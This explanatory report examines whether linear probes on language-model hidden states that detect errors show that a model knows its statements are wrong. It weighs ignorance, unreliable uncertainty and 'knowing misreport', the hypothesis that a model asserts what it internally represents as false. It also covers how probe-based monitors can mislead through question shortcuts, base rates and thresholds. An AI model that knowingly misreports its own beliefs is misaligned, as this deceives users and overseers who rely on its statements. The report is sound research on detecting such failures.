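# Whether a probe that detects errors shows that a language model knows it is wrong

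## What a correctness probe measures, and three ways to explain its disagreement with the model

A language model can state something false with apparent confidence while a probe, a simple classifier that reads numbers from inside the model, marks the statement as probably wrong. Researchers have found this disagreement in factual questions, arithmetic and longer mathematical reasoning, mostly in open models of up to about 72 billion parameters. Some take it as a sign that the model knows the statement is wrong but makes it anyway. Others suspect that the probe produces the judgment itself rather than reading it from the model.

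In an invented example, a model has to prove that whenever 12 divides n², 36 also divides n². Its proof includes the step "since 12 divides n², 12 divides n." The theorem is true, but the step is false because 12 divides 6² but not 6. When a user asks how sure it is of the step, the model answers 95 percent. A probe applied to the model's activations at the end of that line gives a 0.9 probability that the step is wrong.

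### Hidden states and the probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms each token's list separately. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and its numbers are called activations. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, has 36 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. The model predicts the next token using only the last layer's hidden state at the last token, so information computed elsewhere must reach that state to affect the prediction.

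A probe's only input is a hidden state. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares using a probe to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

The recipe that Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, followed is typical. They had a model work through 100 mathematics problems and kept each trace, meaning the written reasoning from one attempt. They labelled a trace 1 if its final answer differed from the reference answer and 0 if it matched, and took the hidden state h at the trace's last token. Then they fitted

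p(wrong | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b shifts the total. Fitting sets w and b so that wrong traces get high probabilities and right ones get low probabilities, with a penalty on large weights, and leaves the language model unchanged. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

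With 2,048 weights and 100 examples, some w will almost always separate the training cases perfectly, even if the labels are random. The probe should therefore be judged on problems that weren't used to train it. Keeping the training and test data separate takes care. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results, partly because rows built from the same source item were in both sets.

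The choice of label matters as much as the fitting. In the invented case the theorem is true, so a label based on the final result could count the whole attempt as right despite its false step. Formal proofs allow stricter labels. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) labelled 1,000 candidate proofs using Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Lean can also check single steps. According to *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), a step that raises no error is locally sound even if the proof as a whole fails. A probe trained on whole-trace labels and then applied to a single step estimates whether the trace will fail, not whether the step is false.

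In this report, "correctness signal" means whatever in the hidden states makes these predictions possible. The term leaves open whether the model knows anything.

### What a good score tells about one step

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen wrong case higher than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Yuan and colleagues report a headline figure of 0.95, for Qwen2.5-3B. On the four other models for which they give held-out results, the AUROC runs from 0.72 to 0.85. Their highest number, 0.977 for a 72-billion-parameter model, deserves some caution because it comes from cross-validation within the 100 training problems. Their smallest model's AUROC fell from 0.918 in cross-validation to 0.724 on new problems.

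Even a sound AUROC measures a probe's performance across many cases, not whether a particular flag is right. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proof steps, of which 100 are wrong. A probe flags 90 of the wrong steps and 90 of the 900 correct ones, so half of its 180 flags are false alarms. The flags are still useful, since a flagged step has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 10 percent for all steps and about 1 percent for unflagged ones. But anyone who claims that the model's internal state shows a particular flagged step to be wrong will be mistaken half the time.

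When errors are rarer, a larger share of the probe's flags is false. If only 10 of the 1,000 steps are wrong and the probe keeps the same rates, it flags 9 wrong steps and 99 sound ones, so 11 of every 12 flags are false. The flag's AUROC is 0.9 in both cases because AUROC measures ranking, which does not depend on how common errors are.

The researcher also chooses the threshold for a flag. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, use by default the threshold that maximizes the rate of correct flags minus the rate of false ones (0.9 − 0.1 in the example). They also try a stricter threshold that only 1 percent of clean cases exceed. A step can be flagged at the default threshold but not at the stricter one, even though the model is the same.

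### What the model itself puts out

Verbalized confidence, the confidence a model states when asked, is one of two common measures to compare with a probe's output. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for instance, shows a model its earlier answer and has it choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Verbalized confidence can stay high on wrong answers that a probe detects.

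The other is the answer margin. We show the model the step, ask whether it is correct, and compare the scores its output layer gives to the two possible answers: margin = score(NO) − score(YES). If sound steps get a margin of −6 and false ones −2, the model answers YES every time, yet the margin separates the two groups perfectly. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found a milder bias toward approval in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. When asked to check its own trivia answers, it confirmed 98 percent of the correct ones and 68 percent of the incorrect ones.

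In a standard model, each output score is a weighted sum of the final hidden state h (after a rescaling), so the answer margin is a linear reading of h, as a last-layer probe is. Researchers fit the probe's weights to labelled errors, while the output layer's weights come from the model's own training. The probe and the model can therefore disagree at that layer because their weights define different directions in the same space.

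### Three explanations

If the explanation is ignorance, nothing in the model represents the step as wrong. The hidden state may still encode the problem's length or the rarity of its topic. These features correlate with errors, and the probe, trained on labels the model never had, combines them into a prediction. Kirin compares the probe to a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard, and who will often be right without looking at the pupil. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this explanation for factual questions. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored associations, and that recall can produce a falsehood as easily as a truth.

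The unreliable uncertainty explanation attributes more to the model. It holds that the model has a graded signal of error, something like doubt about the step from n² to n, but that this signal is weak, badly calibrated or poorly connected to what the model writes. The 95 percent would then be a poor report of a real but partial signal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that a classifier of single statements may succeed by picking up uncertainty, and that knowing an answer is wrong does not guarantee knowing the right one.

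Knowing misreport is the strongest claim. It means that the model represents the step as wrong, in a state that functions enough like a belief to count as one, and asserts the step anyway. Lying would also require some kind of intent. A confident disagreement between probe and output does not establish knowing misreport. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier papers in using "deception" for cases where the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong, but adds that such a disagreement is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and say another.

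### Where the explanations part

The three accounts fit the bare fact of disagreement equally well. They predict different things in four tests.

| Test | Ignorance | Unreliable uncertainty | Knowing misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the probe with baselines that see only the text or the question | A good enough baseline catches up | The probe keeps some lead when difficulty is equal | The probe keeps its lead even on errors that look like sound work |
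| Recalibrate the model's own output scores | Little gain, since the scores hold little about error | A large gain if the fault is one of scale | A gain that disappears when the reason to misreport changes |
| Intervene on the signal | No orderly change in the model's judgement | Confidence or abstention shifts by degrees | The model stops or starts acting on the claim as true |
| Change the speaker or the incentive | Any change follows the wording | Both signal and report may drift, without following the incentive | The signal stays while the report changes |

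The result of the baseline test depends heavily on the baseline. Yuan and colleagues compared their probe, reading only the first step of a trace, with a classifier that counts words in the same step. The probe scored 0.79 and the classifier 0.59, a difference they call concealment. But a word counter is a weak baseline. On a synthetic logic task, Kirin's probe also beat a word counter, 0.758 against 0.641, but a fine-tuned language model reading the same 48 tokens reached 0.770. (The fine-tuned model dropped to 0.523 when the answers were labelled another way, so the tie is not very stable.) A stronger baseline is easy to add. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses one built on eleven features of the text, including how often the model backtracks. Neither a lead nor a tie settles whether the model knows it is wrong, since a probe can lead by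 reading a correlate of error that isn't visible in the text, and a model that does know may leave signs of it in what it writes.

Recalibration means adjusting the model's scores to match observed error rates, for instance by moving the point at which YES becomes NO. It can repair a model that always answers YES but tends to do so by a larger margin when YES is correct. It cannot raise AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, because stretching or shifting them preserves that order. Recalibration can therefore remove only part of the disagreement between probe and model. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage in two older models to better calibration on uncertain answers, and recalibration could in principle recover that part. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes nearly halved the calibration error of verbalized confidence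 on factual recall and logic, and also raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15. Rescaling the stated confidences could not produce the AUROC gain. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one reason. It reports that the directions predicting accuracy and stated confidence are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. That looks more like a poor connection between the two than a wrong scale, though it would also fit a probe that reads correlates of accuracy the model doesn't use.

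The usual intervention is steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the hidden states while the model generates text. In the version Yuan and colleagues used,

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is the probe's w scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 removes the component along the probe's direction, and a larger α reverses it. If the model uses that component to judge its steps, its behaviour should move accordingly. A failed attempt is hard to interpret, because the direction that best predicts errors need not be the one the model computes with. Steering can work on neighbouring signals: *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment on Gemma models in which a direction specific to verbal confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer.

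Changing the speaker or the incentive bears most directly on knowing misreport, but it is awkward to do with a language model. The standard method with people is to pay them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if a claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false, where x is the confidence they announce. They then earn the most on average by announcing their actual confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a model cannot receive the payment and may not care about it. Incentives therefore have to come from instructions, which change the model's input, or from training, which changes the model itself.

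The speaker is easier to vary. We can present the line about n as a student's work and ask the same model to mark it. Kumaran and colleagues did something similar. On a scale where 0 means no discrimination, Gemma scored 1.67 at telling its own right answers from its wrong ones, and between 2.57 and 5.08 when the answers to check were foils it had not written. It also leaned less towards YES when checking the foils. But the foils were different answers, and the most implausible were the easiest to reject, so the comparison can't separate the effect of authorship from that of difficulty. A clean test would keep the sentence fixed and change only the speaker. Even then, the signal may change. *Not One Belief* cites work on dialogues between two models in which a partner's assertion shifted a model's internal representation of whether a proposition is true. A signal about the model's own answer,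 rather than about the sentence, could also change simply because the answer is no longer presented as the model's own.

Different errors may have different explanations. When Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements in their two models over three sets of questions, confident disagreements were rare in two sets and common only in the third, where the probe also made many mistakes. Cheang and colleagues find that probes catch errors about obscure subjects much more readily than errors that follow a strong but misleading association. The 90 wrong steps that the probe caught among the 1,000 could also be a mixture. The probe may have flagged some only because the problem was hard, and others because the model carried a real sign of trouble. The overall AUROC would not show which group the step about n belongs to.

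## The case that the model is ignorant and the probe supplies the verdict

A doctor can sometimes tell from a patient's stiff walk that the patient has Parkinson's disease, though the patient may suspect nothing. The doctor learned from earlier, confirmed cases which ways of walking go with the disease. According to the ignorance explanation, a probe reads a language model in the same way. The model's hidden state contains the symptoms of an error, and the researcher's labels serve as the confirmed cases. The verdict "wrong" first appears when the probe's weights combine those symptoms into a score.

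### How labels can put the verdict in the probe

Fitting a probe gives weight to any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not the model uses that feature as a sign of error. Suppose a model answers 500 science questions and 500 history questions, and gets 20 percent of the science questions and 70 percent of the history questions wrong. Its hidden states encode the topic, because the model needs the topic to answer. A probe that reads only the topic will rate every history answer as more likely to be wrong than every science answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.75 (counting ties as half). The probe learns from the labels that the model is worse at history, and the model itself may have no record of this.

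Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, find this pattern in datasets that researchers use to test such probes. In one of them, the success rate of LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, is skewed towards 0 or 1 depending on the domain of the question. The form of the question also affects the success rate, since a guesser gets a two-way choice right half the time and an open question almost never. They also describe a dataset that lists only "physics" as the field of Daniel Bernoulli, who worked in several, so a model that correctly names another of his fields is marked wrong. A probe can predict such marks by learning which domains have faulty answer keys, even if the model doesn't know that its answer is missing from the key.

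To measure how much of a probe's success comes from the question alone, Seo and colleagues estimate the score achievable from question information and subtract it from the probe's score. They conclude that existing methods rely heavily on the question. But the subtraction assumes that information about the question and information about the model's knowledge contribute separately, and they may overlap. If the model fails on history questions because it lacks the facts, then the topic and the lack of knowledge predict the same errors, and the subtraction attributes all of the overlap to the question.

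When a probe is trained on labels, a good score shows that the hidden state contains enough information to predict the error, but not that anything in the model makes that prediction. Unsupervised probes are meant to avoid this objection by doing without labels.

### Errors that look like recall

If the probe detects symptoms of error, it should miss errors that have none. Cheang and colleagues tested this by sorting a model's factual errors according to how the model produced them. In their example, Barack Obama's name often appears with Chicago in training data, and this association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly. The same association can lead the model to say that he was born there, which they call an associated hallucination. When a model gives a wrong birthplace for someone who rarely appears in its training data, the answer isn't based on such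 an association, and they call it an unassociated hallucination.

The experiment used 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, Cheang and colleagues blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to later tokens, and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

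They then trained detectors to tell correct answers from one type of error at a time, with 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 of each for testing. The AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B were:

| What the detector reads | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
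| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last row fits the ignorance explanation well. Page views, which come from outside the model, detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do. Among the least-viewed people, 94 percent of answers were unassociated errors, so a detector could do well there just by detecting that the person is obscure. Among the most-viewed people, 14 percent of answers were associated errors, and page views did not help detect them.

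Fine-tuning gave a similar result without any probe. Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse on 1,000 unassociated errors and to keep answering the questions it got right. It then refused on 82 percent of new unassociated errors. It refused on 28 percent of associated errors and 29.5 percent of questions it had answered correctly, so it did not separate those two groups. Training on associated errors raised refusals on them only to 33 percent.

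Part of the result follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They picked out associated errors because these depend on the person's name as strongly as correct answers do, so some similarity inside the model was certain. They concede this for the attention measurements but point to other interventions, on the hidden states, that show the same similarity. The probe on the last token also read only the final layer, which may not be where the signal is clearest. Even so, 0.69 is well above chance. Something in the hidden state separates some associated errors from correct answers when neither fame nor the answer's probability can, and an account based purely on recall has to explain what that is.

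The false step about n resembles the Chicago error. "Since 12 divides n², 12 divides n" copies a rule that holds for primes. For example, if 7 divides n², then 7 divides n. A model that wrote the step by following this pattern might be in much the same state as when it applies the rule correctly. The probe's score of 0.9 would then have to come from something else, such as the kind of problem. This is a conjecture, since the experiment covered only short facts about people, in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

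### Predictions made before there is an answer

Probes can predict an error before the model has written a word of its answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took the hidden state at the last token of a question, before six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters began to reply. Their probe needs no iterative fitting. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model went on to answer correctly (μ₁) and for those it got wrong (μ₀), and used the difference as the direction:

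w = μ₁ − μ₀, score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where μ is the midpoint of the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w.

A high score from the probe predicts a correct answer. Trained on general trivia, the probe reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 on new trivia questions, 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.60. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that success at recalling facts and success at reasoning have different directions in the hidden state. The state does contain some information about the word problems, because probes trained on GSM8K classified about two thirds of the cases correctly, compared with half for the probes trained on trivia.

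A prediction made before the model answers can't be recognition that the answer is wrong, because there is no answer yet. Suppose the model answers one question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and gets six right. The probe reads the same hidden state before every attempt, so it gives all ten the same score and can't rank the four wrong answers above the six right ones, however well it ranks different questions. The score estimates the model's chance of getting the question wrong, whereas recognizing an error requires judging a particular answer.

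One objection is that the model has already settled on its answer by the end of the question. This has some force for a one-word answer, because the model produces the first word from its hidden state at that point. The objection is much weaker for a proof, because when the model has read only the theorem about n², it may be many lines away from the false step, and a different run might never reach that step.

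Information in the question that predicts whether the model will err can also inflate the score of a probe that reads later tokens, because attention carries that information forward. A probe at the end of a finished answer may be using the same information as a probe at the end of the question. Only the improvement over the earlier probe could come from recognizing the error, and even that might come from other clues in the answer's text.

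The failure on word problems turns out to be a failure of transfer. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained question-only probes directly on mathematics and got AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.85, usually well above a baseline that uses only the words of the question. (For one small model, question length did better than the linear probe, 0.73 against 0.68.) On competition problems with difficulty ratings based on school students' results, probes predicted the ratings more accurately than they predicted the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 against 0.40 to 0.64. So these hidden states most clearly encode how hard people find the problem, which is a fact about the problem. But a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, so the states also contain information specific to the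 model.

The linear probe's forecasts became worse as the model reasoned for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at low and high reasoning settings. The model's success rate rose from 87 to 92 percent, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. We would expect this if the outcome depends increasingly on reasoning that the model hasn't yet done when the probe reads its activations. But a non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so part of the information was present in a form that a linear probe misses.

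### Reading another model instead

If the probe supplies the verdict from features of the question, it shouldn't matter much which model's hidden states it reads. We can test this by giving the same questions to a second model and training a probe on its hidden states to predict whether the first model will answer correctly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the name "privileged access hypothesis" for the idea that a model can reach information about itself that outside observers can't reliably recover. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) requires a model with privileged access to outperform another model that has the same external information.

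Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison with probes in *Masked by Consensus*. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. On the full test sets, a probe on a peer's hidden states predicted a model's results about as well as a probe on the model's own states. This held for all three models in mathematics and for Qwen and Llama on factual questions. Gemma's own states gave a small advantage on factual questions, but they were also usually the best peer states for predicting the other models' results, so the advantage may only mean that Gemma encodes questions well.

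Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this tie was partly an artefact. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics problems. If Llama's hidden state contains a private sign that Llama will fail, that sign will therefore usually predict Qwen's failure too. So they trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong.

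On the factual questions among these, the model's own states did better than the best peer's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. On the mathematics questions, the model's own states had no consistent advantage at any depth. The peer's states usually did better on one of the mathematics sets, but that set has only 142 to 216 disagreements for each pair of models.

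The factual advantage is small. The paper reports it as about 5 percent of the distance remaining to a perfect score. In a version of the test that adds the larger Qwen-3-32B, the advantage on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, is between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. The published figures imply that Gemma's own probe scored about 0.53 on these disagreements and the best peer's about 0.50. At the best layer the gap rises to 0.08, but the own-model probe still scores below 0.6. The selection of questions also handicaps the peer. On every question in the subset, a sign in the peer's hidden state that the peer will succeed is misleading about whether the other model will. The gap is good evidence that hidden states hold something specific to each model, but it overstates how much a researcher would gain from that information on ordinary questions.

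Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in larger models using a different method. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, they fine-tuned whole models to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Llama3-70B predicted its own results with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted its own with 78.2 percent. Each predicted the other's results about as well. When the predictors also saw the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject matter.

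That result complicates tests in which the second model reads a finished answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes usually lose only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC when they judge text from another model. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) finds that each detector generally works best on its own model's answers, but that the size of the model it reads matters more. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) finds an outside model at least as good at locating where a false passage begins, although two of its simpler decoders do slightly better with the model that wrote the text. An outside model may succeed in such tests because it knows the right answer, in which case its success is weak evidence of what the first model's states contain.

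Ashuach and colleagues fitted a new probe to each model's hidden states, which tests whether the information is there at all. *CHORD* (2026) instead takes a probe fitted to one 8-billion-parameter model and applies the same weights to another model's hidden states, and the AUROC drops almost to chance. This doesn't contradict Ashuach and colleagues' result, because each model arranges its hidden states in its own way, so there is no reason to expect weights fitted to one to work on another.

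### What a tie leaves open

If a probe reading another model's activations predicts a model's errors as well as a probe reading its own, that counts against privileged access, the idea that a model has information about its own errors that other models lack. It does not show that the model lacks the signal or makes no use of it. Two language models trained on much the same text may both carry a sign that a question is beyond them, and each may use its own copy. Similarly, a researcher could predict from one person's complaints about a cold room whether another person there is cold, even though both of them feel it.

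Some evidence suggests that models use a signal of this sort themselves and respond more cautiously because of it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that when a model answered "I don't know" without being invited to, its hidden state before it began answering was usually at the low end of their direction. They also describe an experiment by Ferrando and colleagues, who found directions that respond to whether the model is familiar with a person or thing. Steering along these directions made a chat model refuse questions or invent answers.

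A model can be familiar with the names in a question without judging whether its answer is right. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained probes on the model's states as it read only those. On the factual datasets, these probes kept between 54 and 75 percent of the original probes' lead over chance, so much of the correctness signal there could be a response to the names. Familiarity can also mislead. A birth year of 1892 for the famous author A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882, was among the wrong answers that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe rated most likely to be right.

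An own-model advantage, if there is one, rules out the simplest form of ignorance, in which the probe reads only features of the question that any model would encode. It is easier to reconcile with Cheang and colleagues' version. Whether a model recalls something about Milne depends on its training, so a probe on that model's own states should have an advantage on factual questions, and the advantage should grow in the layers where recall takes place. Ashuach and colleagues interpret their result this way. A model could have a private record that recall succeeded without anything that marks the recalled year as false.

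Mathematics offers less evidence against the model's ignorance, because probes on a model's own hidden states do no better there than probes on another model's. But those probes read only the problem, so they could only forecast failure. The comparison didn't test whether the model's hidden state at the end of the line about n contains something that another model's would lack after reading the same line.

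## The case that the model has an uncertainty signal it uses badly

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma approved most of its own wrong trivia answers but nearly all of its right ones, so its approval still carried some information about which answers were wrong. According to the unreliable uncertainty explanation, such cases are typical, and something goes wrong between the model's signal of error and its answer.

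### Sorting disagreements by confidence

In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed sorting disagreements between a probe and a model by how confident each is. One of their examples is the question "Is Sting a police officer?", to which a language model gave a high probability of yes. (Sting is a musician who sang in a band called The Police.) Suppose the model's output puts 0.9 on yes. If the probe puts 0.55 on no, Liu and colleagues call the case confabulation, a confident wrong output where the probe is unsure. If the probe puts 0.95 on no, they call it "deception", though they don't take it as proof that the model believes one thing and says another. Their third class, heterogeneity, describes whole sets of questions. The probe may do better on some questions and the output on others, and the probe is then more accurate overall if it does better on more of them.

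They tested two models that are now very old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three datasets. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions from web searches, SciQ contains science exam questions, which they cut down to one right and one wrong answer, and CREAK contains true and false claims written by crowdworkers. The model's answer was the option to which it gave more probability. The probe was a linear classifier on the last hidden state of the last layer. GPT-J's accuracies, in percent, were:

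| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

The average scores almost two points higher than the probe on SciQ, so the output must contain information about the right answer that the linear probe misses. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the hidden state contains the truth and the output only distorts it.

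GPT-J's probe was also well calibrated, meaning it was right about as often as its probabilities implied. The model's output was reasonably well calibrated on SciQ but poorly calibrated on the other two datasets. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each experiment. They think a better one would probably have changed the mix of disagreements, especially on CREAK, the only dataset where confident contradictions were common.

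The comparison gave the probe an advantage, because it learned from many labelled examples while the model answered without any. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true question-answer pairs, its output was 6.9 percent more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 percent more accurate on CREAK. The probe was still 1.7 percent more accurate on BoolQ.

One problem with the sorting is that it relies on the probe's confidence, which may differ from the model's. A probe that has found little useful information will give probabilities near 0.5 however sure the model is, because those values lower its training loss. So a case of confabulation may reflect uncertainty in the model's internal state or only in the probe. The answer margin doesn't have this problem, since it uses the model's own output weights.

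### Ranking and threshold

Scores can rank answers well and still lead to bad decisions, because a decision also depends on a threshold. In an invented example, we ask a model whether each of six conclusions follows from its premises. Three of them do. For each conclusion, we record the answer margin as score(YES) − score(NO). This reverses the earlier formula, so that the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero.

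| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5.1 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 4.4 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.2 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 2.3 | YES | NO |
| Invalid | 1.5 | YES | NO |

All six margins are above zero, so the model always says YES and gets three out of six right, which is chance accuracy. But in eight of the nine possible pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, the valid one has the higher margin, so the AUROC is 0.89. Moving the threshold to 2.8 gets five right with the same margins. No threshold can get all six right without a better ranking, because one invalid conclusion has a higher margin (3.6) than a valid one (3.2).

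For decades, psychologists who study perception have distinguished the ranking, which they call sensitivity, from the threshold, which they call the criterion. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applies their theory to language models and argues that the usual measures are incomplete. AUROC does not measure the threshold, and the ranking is missing from calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy. A model that gives every answer 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

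It isn't always obvious whether an adjustment affects the threshold or the ranking. Cacioli predicted that temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, would move only the threshold. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 did move the threshold, but it also raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15 while the answers became less accurate. So before we attribute a model's failure to its threshold, we need to check that the ranking stays roughly the same when the threshold moves.

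### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found the pattern of the six numbers in a real model, the 600-million-parameter Qwen3-0.6B. They asked it to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. They used 600 valid conclusions and 600 invalid ones. They made each invalid conclusion by making one change to the meaning of a valid one, usually by adding or removing a negation. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50 percent.

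Its answer margin nevertheless had an AUROC of 0.887, and a linear probe on its hidden states reached 0.964. The arguments came from 30 logical structures, each applied to 20 topics. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for all 30, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorizing how a particular form of argument turns out.

All 1,200 margins were above zero, and their mean was 4.6 standard deviations above it. Villuri and colleagues then fitted only a new threshold, again on 29 structures at a time. Accuracy on the left-out structures rose from 50 to 81 percent. The new threshold was about 2.93, which corresponds to a 95 percent probability of YES if YES and NO are the only options (1 / (1 + e^(−2.93)) ≈ 0.95). For this model and this question, that probability was roughly the dividing line between valid and invalid conclusions.

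This result answers part of the case for ignorance, the claim that the verdict comes from the researcher's labels. The answer margin doesn't depend on those labels, and the single fitted number shifts all 1,200 margins by the same amount, so it can't be what ranks the invalid conclusions below the valid ones. Villuri and colleagues got the same 81 percent without labels by placing the threshold at the median margin, using only the fact that half the conclusions were valid.

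Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the new threshold. They brought the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 82 percent, while AUROC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after). The order of the margins changed somewhat (the rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.79), so the examples mostly moved the threshold but may have had some other effect too. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90 percent, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve, presumably because the model worked further on the problem as it reasoned.

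The position of the threshold depends heavily on how the model is asked. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero in either direction (rank correlation −0.93). When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance, however good the ranking was. A model's unhedged answer to one prompt is therefore weak evidence of what it would answer if asked differently.

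The 0.6B model was already biased toward YES before it was trained on human approval, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The 4B model did not have this bias before or after that training. In this case, at least, we can explain the misreport without assuming that the model had a reason to misreport, such as winning human approval.

### What changes with size

Villuri and colleagues ran the same test on larger models from the same family:

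| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice forced between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the answer margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The larger models' thresholds are already well placed, so fitting a new one adds almost nothing to forced-choice accuracy. The 8B model's free answers are poor because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's lead over the margin shrinks from 0.076 to 0.010 and then to 0.008, and the confidence interval at 8B barely excludes zero. For this task, probing the 8B model's internals adds very little to what its output scores already provide.

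### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are uninformative, for example because it always answers YES, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing the margin with the probe. In the miscalibrated case, the margin ranks well but falls on one side of the threshold, so moving the threshold should repair the answers. In the concealed case, the probe ranks well but the margin ranks near chance (0.5). The output weights do not pick up the direction that the probe uses, and no threshold will help. "Concealed" describes this mismatch and does not imply a motive. If both the margin and the probe rank near chance, the verdict is absent, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

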